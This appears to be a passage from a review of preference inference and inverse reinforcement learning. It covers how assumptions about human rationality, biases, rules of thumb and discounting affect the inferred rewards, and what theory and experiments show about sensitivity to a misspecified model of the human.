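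*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives some idea of what people assume when they infer preferences from choices. In its experiments, 85 students received cards that each showed one person's choice. One group saw choices between bags of candy. A card might show someone taking a bag with only candy X over a bag with four other candies, or taking X and three others over a single candy. This group ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. The other group saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

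The researchers compared the rankings with a model of an observer who assumes that choosers add up the value of everything in each option and follow the Boltzmann formula. The observer starts with the same expectations about every candy and updates them by Bayes' rule. Choosing X alone over four other candies is then strong evidence of liking X, because few people would do it unless they particularly liked X. Choosing four candies that include X over a single candy is weak evidence, because nearly anyone would. The model's ranking correlated at 0.98 with the students' average ranking for candy and at 0.90 for shocks. In an earlier report, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp gave the average error for candy as 2.3 places out of 47.

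Jern and colleagues also tested whether observers were using surface clues, such as the number of items in the chosen bag. For candy, a regression on ten clues performed worse than the observer model, even though the researchers fitted only the regression to the students' answers. For the shock rankings, however, some single clue fitted 21 of the 39 students in that analysis better than the observer model did, though the best clue varied from student to student. Some people may therefore have used a shortcut to judge other people's choices, but this evidence is only suggestive because statistical fitting gave the clues an advantage.

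In another experiment, 30 people compared pairs of choice records. They judged that someone who had chosen the same option repeatedly had a stronger preference for it than someone who had chosen it once. If people always chose what they liked best, repetition would add no information. So observers seem to expect some randomness in choices, or influences they can't see.

These experiments support the view that people share assumptions about how others choose, but they don't show that the assumptions are right. The choosers were hypothetical, so there were no true preferences to check the answers against. The assumptions that fitted best were also nearly the same as those in standard preference learning. *The Child as Econometrician* likewise models children as assuming that people pick the option they value most. An observer who thinks this way would misread the sauce shopper just as the shop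 does. None of the experiments tested whether people can tell when someone is choosing by a rule of thumb.

### Looking at how a decision is made

When a person's behaviour fits more than one explanation of their values, evidence about how they chose can separate those explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

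If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could read the code to see how she decides whether to call. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below 50%. But the analyst would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that, and human brains have no such labels.

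Response times are easier to get. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, note that choices show the direction of a preference but little of its strength, while faster answers indicate stronger preferences. But timing is still behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, and inferring preferences from it requires an assumption about what makes people answer quickly. A job-seeker who checks only whether an offer includes a day at home may answer quickly even when it matters only slightly more to them than the holiday.

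### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. They try to recover the rewards behind sequences of decisions, such as when to replace a bus engine. Rawat and Rust's survey shows that the standard models in this field and in IRL use nearly the same mathematics. Choices in both follow the Boltzmann formula for multi-step tasks.

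Even under this assumption, choices can't determine the reward of each option, because the formula uses only differences in reward. If a shopper takes brand A 60% of the time, brand B 30% and nothing 10%, then A's reward is about 0.7 points higher than B's and 1.8 points higher than that of taking nothing, but all three rewards remain unknown. Each situation has one more unknown reward than it has independent probabilities.

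Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities is a reward function that always fits. Under this reward function, a chooser has no reason to look ahead. For choices with some randomness, it is the counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy reading, and it treats the shopper as valuing each action according to how often they take it.

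The usual solution is to choose an "anchor" action in each situation, such as buying nothing, and assume that its reward is known. The analyst can then work out all the other rewards, if they also know how actions lead to consequences and how much the chooser discounts the future. Rawat and Rust describe a more general condition, which they credit to van der Laan and colleagues. The analyst needs a known way of choosing that gives an average reward of zero in every situation. Always taking the anchor action is one example, and picking among all actions at random is another. Van der Laan and colleagues allow the average to be any known number, which might come from separate data on rewards. In every situation, the analyst needs information about rewards that the choices don't provide.

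A wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions without worsening the fit to observed choices. Suppose a shopper buys a jar of sauce each week to use the following week. Going a week without sauce lowers their welfare by 3 points, and buying a jar lowers it by 1. An analyst who assumes that buying nothing is always worth zero, even in a week without sauce, will conclude that buying a jar is worth about 2 points in itself (if the shopper cares about next week almost as much as this one). This conclusion fits every purchase. Suppose a relative then starts sending the shopper a jar every week. The shopper no longer has a reason to buy sauce, but the analyst predicts that they will keep buying it.

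Some anchors are more believable than others. Rawat and Rust discuss a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the anchor was that leaving the story is worth zero. That is easier to accept than that going without dinner is worth zero.

Analysts also usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that the chooser's beliefs about what will happen are correct. This assumption fails for the person who walked to the closed café. Some economists instead assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players, assuming that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They explained poor choices of where to serve as the result of mistaken beliefs about what would work. The method suits tennis because there is little doubt about what the players want.

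The analyst usually also assumes a discount factor, which sets how much the future counts. If that factor is wrong, an impatient person may appear not to care about the later benefit at all.

Analysts can answer some questions without an anchor. Van der Laan and colleagues show that, as long as consequences and the discount factor stay the same, choices determine how much better one way of acting is than another and how the same chooser would respond if an option disappeared. For example, an analyst could predict what the shopper would do if the shop stopped stocking brand A. These results generally do not hold when actions have different consequences, as with the relative's jars.

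Successful predictions can also support a set of assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, one of them on a school subsidy programme in Mexico, in which researchers fitted a model to a control group and then accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave in a field experiment. Such success is good evidence against many rival models, but it cannot rule out a reading with both signs reversed, which makes exactly the same predictions.

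An analyst who assumes less about how rational people are can learn less about their values from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers choosers who are still learning and who, in the long run, do about as well as the best fixed strategy. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how the other actions compare. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, an analyst can estimate the whole reward function and put a limit on the error. The extra information comes from the learner's mistakes, because under the Boltzmann formula worse mistakes are rarer. That information is only as reliable as the assumption that the learner's mistakes follow the formula.

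The identification conditions do not cover people who choose by rules of thumb. Rawat and Rust observe that computers now beat every human at chess, so people are evidently not perfect optimisers, and that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who satisfice. Suppose a shopper finds two jars equally good but takes the one at eye level 19 times in 20, whichever brand the shop puts there. With the right anchor, the right discount factor and accurate beliefs, the method still returns a single reward function, which rates the eye-level jar 2.9 points higher.

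## Building the shortcut into the inference

The method that credits the eye-level jar with 2.9 extra points has no way to represent a shopper who just takes the nearest jar. An analyst can add one by listing several ways in which the shopper might choose, working out what each would lead to under each possible reward function, and using Bayes' rule to judge the combinations together:

P(R, bias | choices) ∝ P(choices | R, bias) P(R) P(bias)

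R is the reward function, and "bias" covers anything else that shapes the choice, such as a rule of thumb, a false belief or a tendency to slip. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability that a person with that reward function and that bias would make the observed choices. The other two factors are how plausible the analyst considered the reward function and the bias before seeing the choices, assuming that reward function and bias are unrelated.

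Suppose the shop puts brand A at eye level for nine weeks, then brand B for one, and the shopper takes the eye-level jar every week. A Boltzmann-rational shopper who likes A 2.2 points more than B would have about a 4% chance of producing this record, because they would probably have taken A in the tenth week too. A shopper who likes both equally but takes the eye-level jar 95% of the time would have about a 60% chance. If the analyst thought the two explanations equally likely at first, the second is now about 15 times as likely as the first.

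The analyst learned this only because the shop moved the jars. If A had stayed at eye level for all ten weeks and the shopper had always taken it, the probabilities would have been 35% and 60%. A third explanation, in which the shopper values eye-level position at 2.9 points for its own sake, fits exactly as well as the shortcut in both cases. Only P(R) and P(bias) can separate these two explanations, so the analyst still has to supply assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann proved cannot come from behaviour.

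The economists' model of NHS managers takes much the same approach, treating each combination of ignored features as a possible bias. AI researchers mostly began with other kinds of bias.

### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applied the recipe to people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. It modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means a more impatient person. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

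A "naive" planner does not foresee the change of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and tries to avoid the temptation. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a small map of restaurants. Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

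The analyst sees only the routes. Evans and colleagues had a computer consider many combinations of restaurant rewards, beliefs about which places were open, impatience and random error, and calculate how well each combination explained a route. Alice's route implies that she either chose almost at random or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnut shop, because she set off towards the café, but not much more, because she stopped for doughnuts on the way.

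In one scenario, the analyst sees one person go out to eat three times, twice to the doughnut shop and once to the café, taking Beth's long way round on the café trip. A Boltzmann-rational model infers that the person prefers the doughnut shop and treats the café trip as noise. The model that includes temptation gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

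This agreement is weak evidence for the model. Both figures are close to an even split, and the 54% has a 7-point margin of error, so there may be no real majority for the café. The 59% also depends on how much random error the analyst expects in advance, and is higher if the analyst thinks large errors are less likely. Still, about half of these people rejected the Boltzmann-rational model's conclusion that the person prefers the restaurant they chose more often.

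Other participants explained single trips. A group of 120 had already seen the person choose the café twice and rated temptation the best explanation of both Alice's route and Beth's. Another 71 had not seen any earlier choices and did not know whether the person had accurate information. They more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference, for example that the person was heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgment for evaluating these methods.

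Later work has extended both parts of the model. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) includes a method that infers goals, rewards, costs and beliefs together, although the method values each goal by its reward minus the cost of the shortest path there. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies theoretically how far behaviour can determine rewards when people discount in ways like Alice's. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 proof by Yao and colleagues that watching experts with different planning horizons can determine both their rewards and their discount factors.

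### Learning the planner from data

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to include. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a neural network to imitate the person's planner, whatever its biases.

Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner, so inferring rewards without knowing the planner requires other assumptions. Both versions of the method assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version, the analyst also knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the analyst uses it to infer rewards in the rest. In the other version, the analyst knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner on simulated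 tasks, and the analyst then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

The researchers tested both versions on simulated choosers, who moved around small grids in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Each chooser either planned without bias or had one of five biases: naive discounting, sophisticated discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence that a move would go as intended, or underconfidence. Each of these six types came with and without Boltzmann noise, making 12 kinds of chooser. The researchers scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted the choosers' moves after the walls were rearranged.

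| Method | Share of maximum reward, average of 12 choosers | Correct predictions for the unbiased, noise-free chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn the planner, starting from nothing | 2.6% | 72.4% |

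Learning the planner earned 7 to 10 percentage points more than assuming Boltzmann rationality. When the analyst dropped the assumption that the person plans well (last row), the inferred rewards became almost worthless, even though this version gave the best predictions.

A neural network also plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. For the unbiased, noise-free chooser, acting on rewards inferred with an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the gain from learning the bias.

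Their full results are more mixed. In these grids, ignoring random error could do far more damage than ignoring a bias. The exact planner allowed for none of the five biases, but it earned at least 96% for four of them when the choosers made no random errors. It earned only 9% for an otherwise unbiased chooser with Boltzmann noise, which helped lower its average across all 12 choosers to 72%.

The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is especially doubtful for rules of thumb. Shah and colleagues note that people may have task-specific shortcuts. Someone who buys sauce by shelf position may compare flats carefully.

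### Why a known bias can help

A biased person can reveal more about what they want than a rational one, if the analyst knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver who has to merge between two cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges the same way whether they care about speed a lot or a little, because merging is the best move either way. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake and goes off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. The short-sighted driver's behaviour therefore shows how much they care about speed.

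The amount that behaviour reveals is the mutual information between the reward function R and the policy π:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the analyst's uncertainty about the reward function before seeing any behaviour, and H(R | π) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. If every reward function leads to the same behaviour, the analyst learns nothing. If each leads to different behaviour, an analyst who knows the planner can work out the reward function exactly.

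Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who each had one of four possible reward functions, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about one bit, equivalent to ruling out two of the four, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none.

They also simulated eight departures from perfect rationality in small random problems, including Boltzmann noise, optimism and an illusion of control. All except a distorted view of gains and losses could, at some strength, make inference more accurate than perfect rationality did. These results are for each bias at its most helpful strength, with an analyst who knows its type and strength. When the researchers instead modelled biased choosers as Boltzmann-rational, the inferences could be worse than the analyst's initial guess.

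Knowing that someone uses a rule of thumb does not always help in this way. If a satisficing shopper passes over two jars and takes the third, the first two were unacceptable and the third was good enough, but the analyst learns nothing about the other nine. If a perfectly rational shopper had taken the third jar, the analyst would know it was at least as good as all eleven others.

### Shortcuts as the best use of limited resources

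An analyst can try to derive people's biases from their limits instead of listing the biases one at a time. According to the theory of computational rationality, people choose as well as they can given limits on their thinking, memory and perception. A shortcut can then be the best policy for someone who cannot examine every option or calculate exactly what each one is worth. The analyst infers the person's reward function and limits together, and the shortcut follows from them.

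*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used this theory to handle context effects, in which the other options on offer change how people choose between two things. In the paper's example, 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% choose one to London, both with free coffee. The seller then adds a decoy, the same London trip without the coffee. If 40% of people now choose London with coffee, the worse London trip has made the better one more popular. The Boltzmann formula rules this out, because under it a new option can only reduce the share of people who choose each existing one.

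De Peuter and colleagues built on a 2016 model by Howes and colleagues. In this model, a person has a rough impression of how good each option is overall and an impression of which of two options ranks higher on each feature. Both impressions can be wrong. The person combines them by Bayes' rule and chooses the option with the highest expected reward.

A decoy matters in this model because it provides evidence. If a hotel's rating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a traveller should expect 50. If the traveller learns that it is rated higher than another such hotel, they should expect about 67. London with coffee is at least as good as the decoy on every feature, while Paris is probably better on some and worse on others, so the comparison favours London.

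Exact calculations with this model take too long, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. They then inferred reward functions from people's choices among hotels, cars and rental properties, and from judgments about which of two voting districts was more compact. Their model predicted held-out choices better than the Bradley–Terry model did in all four datasets, but the improvement was often small. For the voting districts, a standard measure of prediction error was less than 2% lower.

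The inferred values improved much more. Small groups of people had separately ranked six sets of districts by compactness. The Bradley–Terry model's rankings matched theirs on about 58% of pairs of districts, compared with 81% for the computationally rational model. Compactness is a judgment about shape rather than something people want, and the researchers needed prior knowledge about the model's settings to get consistent rankings. But the comparison is valuable because it checks the inferred values against something other than more choices of the same kind.

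A likely explanation for this improvement is that the model allows for people who compare options feature by feature. Someone with only a vague overall impression of each option will rely more on which one is ahead on each feature, and so choose somewhat like a person who tallies. Decoys cannot explain the improvement, because each choice involved only two districts.

A simpler method, though, predicted the car choices better than the model did. It learns from data how the options on offer change the weight on each feature. *DeepHalo* (2026) also learns context effects from data, with a neural network. It gives each option a basic value and then adjusts that value for the other options present, so a decoy appears as a positive adjustment to the option it favours. The analyst still has to decide whether the adjustment reflects a mistake or something the person values.

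De Peuter and colleagues suggest extending their model to ratings of language model outputs, but the model does not yet account for the work of reading and interpreting the responses. Horter and colleagues make a simpler change for RLHF, letting β vary with how reliable they expect each comparison to be.

### What people leave out

Computational rationality can also explain why people ignore things. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who decides which objects to consider before planning a route. The score for a set of objects is how well the driver would do with a plan based only on those objects, minus one point per object. Ignoring a car parked on the far side of the road saves a point and does no harm. Drivers also have habits, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may ignore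 ice even when it matters.

The researchers simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice and sometimes slid on it. They then gave an ordinary IRL method the true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. Such a bonus would be a mistake because the driver did not like ice, and it also failed to reproduce the driving. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted driver largely avoided the second, moved more erratically and sometimes missed the destination. A more complicated reward function might have fitted better.

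With the attention model, Banerjee and colleagues could estimate how strongly simulated drivers tended to ignore ice and traffic cones. Estimates for parked cars were less accurate because the danger of hitting one was great enough to outweigh the drivers' habits. In scenes based on real traffic, 12 minutes of simulated driving was enough to recover the biases. But they assumed throughout that they knew what the drivers wanted. They leave it to future work to infer rewards and attention together and to test the method on real drivers.

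Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, also infer limits rather than rewards. Their simulated players pay to uncover numbers on a branching tree and then choose a path through it. The researchers try to infer how many steps ahead a player looks and how many numbers the player can remember. The shape of the tree affects what they can learn, and no single tree was best for every purpose. On a tree with only two steps, for example, a player who looks two steps ahead plans the same way as one who looks three steps ahead, so the researchers can't tell them apart.

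Two robotics projects infer what people want while allowing for limits on their attention or planning. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people give some initial demonstrations and then others aimed at particular features. The method fits one reward function to all the demonstrations but assumes the person may pay attention to different features in each set. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a demonstrator's intent, written as a computer program, assuming the person has limited ability to plan the task and the movements.

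Attention is harder to infer when the only data are comparisons between two options. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, modifies the Bradley–Terry model so that

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β(r(A) − r(B))

where β depends on how much attention the person gives that pair, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first option. If people choose A about half the time, the options may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice.

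Xing shows that uneven attention can make a Bradley–Terry fit rank options wrongly even when most people choose correctly in every pair. Suppose A is worth 2 points, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. A's advantages are hard to see, so people choose A over B and A over C only 60% of the time. C's weaknesses are obvious next to B, so people choose B over C 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, because B's large lead over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

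Adding attention to the model does not solve this problem alone. Xing proves that any reward function and any levels of attention can reproduce the same choices, given suitable defaults. The analyst must either limit how attention and defaults can vary or get other evidence, such as response times or eye movements. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 method by Hoiles and colleagues that assumes people use their attention as well as they can, given the effort it takes, and recovers both the rewards and that effort.

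### Models of rules of thumb

Most of these methods change one part of an otherwise rational calculation. Hyperbolic discounting changes how much later rewards count, and a false belief changes what the person expects to happen. In both cases the person still adds up rewards, whereas someone who follows a lexicographic rule does not.

| Model | Departure from ideal choice | Covers a true heuristic? |
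|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | False beliefs, hyperbolic discounting, random error | No |
| Shah and colleagues | Discounting, short-sightedness, misjudged probabilities, random error | Not tested |
| Chan and colleagues | Eight changes to a rational planner, including noise | Only short-sighted planning |
| De Peuter and colleagues | Imperfect impressions of options and features | Partly, since people may rely on which option is ahead |
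| Banerjee and colleagues | Ignored objects | Yes, but assumes known rewards |
| Economists' models of ignored features | Ignored features | Yes |

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) includes models of Take The Best and tallying alongside a full weighted sum, but its purpose is to explain behaviour rather than infer values. Cousins and colleagues learn individuals' decision rules from their choices, including the feature-by-feature rules people use in kidney allocation.

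An analyst can include such a rule in the recipe by giving it a probability for each choice. Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that the job-seeker follows a lexicographic rule but slips one time in twenty, or chooses Boltzmann-rationally with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The job-seeker then turns down three extra weeks of holiday for a day a week at home. This choice has a probability of 95% under the rule and 12% under the weights, so the rule is now about eight times as likely as the weights.

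The analyst will find it harder to work out how much the job-seeker values each perk. If the analyst assumes that people consider features in order of importance, the choices show only that the day at home matters most, followed by holiday and then coffee. Suppose the analyst divides 100 points of value among the three perks and initially considers every division equally likely. Given the order, the best estimates are 61, 28 and 11 points, with a one-in-four chance that holiday and coffee together are worth more than the day at home. If the job-seeker does choose this way, further choices will not change these figures. The 4-2-1 weights correspond to similar values of 57, 29 and 14 points, but an analyst using Bradley–Terry would become more confident in them with every choice.

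## What happens when the assumed shortcut is the wrong one

The analyst who compared a lexicographic rule with the 4-2-1 weights could only find the better of those two explanations. If the job-seeker tallies perks, or uses a rule nobody has thought of, both explanations are wrong, but Bayes' rule will still give one of them a higher probability. No list of planners is complete, so it matters how wrong the inferred values can be when the assumed planner is nearly right.

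### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes about the planner an analyst can afford to make. Suppose the analyst assumes a planner f, but the person's real planner is g. The person's true reward function is R*, so the analyst sees the behaviour g(R*) and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed planner:

f(R′) = g(R*)

The method is robust to the mistake if every R′ that solves this equation is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The looser standard requires both reward functions to make the same courses of action best. The stricter one also requires them to rank all courses of action in the same order, which matters when the best one is unavailable. The analyst has unlimited data, so any error comes from assuming the wrong planner.

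| Planner the analyst assumes | Real planners that still reveal the best course of action | Real planners that still reveal the whole order |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | No other planner | No other planner |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for variety | No simple description | The same, with a different weight on the bonus |

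An analyst who assumes that people choose perfectly treats every choice as the best available, so any mistake can mislead them. An analyst who uses the Boltzmann-rational model will still identify the best option correctly if it is always the one the person chooses most often, even if the person's errors are nothing like those the formula predicts.

A rule of thumb may not meet this condition. Suppose the job-seeker values holiday and coffee together more than a day at home. If one offer has the holiday and coffee and the other has the day at home, a job-seeker following the lexicographic rule picks the worse offer, and the analyst infers that it is the better one. The sauce shopper's choices don't meet the condition either, because shelf position decides between equally good jars.

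Inferring the whole order of a person's rewards correctly is harder. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a wrong β scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so their order stays the same, but any other mistake in the model can change the order. Skalse and Abate (2024) give reasons to expect a similar pattern in many other models whose choices vary smoothly with reward, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

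### How a small mistake can reverse the answer

None of the usual models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about the results of actions, under either standard. But these standards treat a slightly wrong reward function the same as a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the size of the error. Its distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all courses of action the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart, which means they are nearly unrelated.

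They proved that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred and true reward functions at least 0.5 apart. They illustrate this with a person who can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. An example about money could have the same structure.

Suppose a saver can either hand over $890 now and get $1,000 back next year, or do nothing. Each dollar is worth 1 point to them, and their discount factor is 0.9, so the $1,000 counts for 900 points today and saving puts them 10 points ahead. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.88, the $1,000 counts for only 880 points and saving appears to lose 10 points, yet the saver usually does it. The analyst can explain this by concluding that each dollar is worth −1 point, which makes handing over $890 a gain and getting $1,000 back a smaller loss after discounting. If the analyst rules out negative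 values, a value of zero fits best.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can badly distort the inferred values, because some changes to a reward function have no effect on behaviour at one discount factor but matter at others. With a discount factor of 0.9, a person who gains 90 points now and loses 100 next year is no better or worse off. The analyst could add this swap to the inferred rewards a thousand times and still predict the same choices. With any other discount factor, the gain and loss don't cancel out, and enough copies of the swap will outweigh everything else the person cares about.

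A wrong assumption about the consequences of actions can do as much damage. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, a person on ice who steps right slides straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each outcome, and another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per step right, so they lead to the same behaviour on ice. On dry ground, where a step right always goes straight, a person with the first reward function wants to step right and a person with the second wants to avoid it.

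The ice example is also a problem for an analyst who has the planner right but wants to use the inferred rewards in a new setting. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models can't guarantee a correct answer if that setting differs even slightly in what actions lead to or how much the future counts. One response is to watch people in several settings. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a proof that if a person's behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one, the learned rewards carry over about as well as the person's own behaviour does. The sauce shopper doesn't meet that condition, because their choices fit a liking for eye-level jars on every shelf, which is not close to what they value.

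Skalse and Abate's broadest result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity* covers any small change in behaviour. If a planner's choices vary smoothly with reward, as they do under the Boltzmann formula, even a tiny change can make an analyst infer a reward function at or near the maximum distance of 1 from the true one. For example, a shopper who likes brand A 0.004 points more than brand B takes A 50.1% of the time (with β = 1). If shelf position lowers this to 49.9%, the analyst concludes that the shopper prefers B.

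Skalse and Abate accept that such cases are not very worrying on their own, because few people have reward functions this close to zero. But the result still holds if the analyst considers only large reward functions. A reward function that gives 1,000 points for every jar is large, but those points don't affect the choice between jars, and the gap between brands can still be only 0.004.

### When errors stay in proportion

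Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also began with a worst case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They proved that when actions vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its maximum.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person likes low numbers but greatly overvalues a range next to 1 that is so narrow it hardly changes the overall pattern of choices. The analyst has seen only one choice, the number 1, and concludes that the person likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's quirk would have to affect exactly the choices the analyst happens to see.

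They then proved that under certain conditions the error stays in proportion:

average squared error in reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from those the assumed model gives for the true reward function, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward parameters move away from their best values.

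For example, a Boltzmann-rational shopper who prefers brand A by 1 point chooses it 73% of the time. If shelf position raises this to 78%, the analyst infers a preference of 1.27 points, which is not far off. But a shopper who prefers A by 5 points chooses it 99.3% of the time, and if shelf position raises this to 99.9%, the analyst infers 6.9 points. When choices are nearly certain, large differences in reward barely affect the fit, so c is small and the bound is loose.

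The main condition is that c is above zero everywhere for both the person and the model. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, because going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They also assume that only one reward function best fits the person's behaviour under the person's real planner. A lexicographic job-seeker breaks this assumption, because their choices show only how they rank the perks.

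Hong and colleagues also derived an upper limit on D when the discount factor is wrong. The limit shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 points, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows D to reach 500. In the shelf example, the change from 73% to 78% gives a D of about 0.006. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula that mistakes about discounting do little harm.

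In the first experiments, simulated people moved around three small grids, where they could settle for a nearby stop worth 1 point or go past lava to a goal worth 3. The analyst had to infer the value of the goal. The people's moves went astray 30% of the time, and some people underestimated this risk while others were short-sighted. In the second set, simulated pilots played the video game Lunar Lander, and the analyst had to infer where the landing pad was. Some pilots misjudged the effect of their engines and others had not finished learning to fly. In both sets, the error in the inferred reward grew with D, but no faster than in proportion to it.

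Ten people then played Lunar Lander. They tended to compensate too little for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human planner. For the analyst's model, they mixed this planner with a near-optimal pilot. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank as the human share of the mixture grew, and a small error in the model never led to a terrible inference.

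These results are encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. The analyst had to infer only one number and knew the rest of the reward function, so there was little room to shift rewards from one step to another. The mixture also moved straight towards the true planner, whereas a researcher who adds hyperbolic discounting to a model may correct one fault and leave several others.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred much richer reward functions from 52 real people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. A standard method assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. Their version lets people look only a short way ahead, and how far depends on the situation. This raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55% to 65% on the road and from 63% to 72%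 on the highway.

The inferred rewards changed much less. The two methods' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway. Training the same method twice gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88, respectively, so correcting the assumption about foresight made little more difference than running the method again. This suggests the original assumption caused limited error here. But both sets of rewards were inferred, so they could be wrong in the same way.

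Collecting more choices does not fix a wrong model. In simulations for *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), artificial raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the analyst had slightly inaccurate descriptions of what the raters were comparing. Extra comparisons reduced the random error but not the error caused by the inaccurate descriptions.

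### Two measures of the same mistake

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to better inferences about what they want. Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to mistakes and that people should use it cautiously. Their theorems are compatible, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure error.

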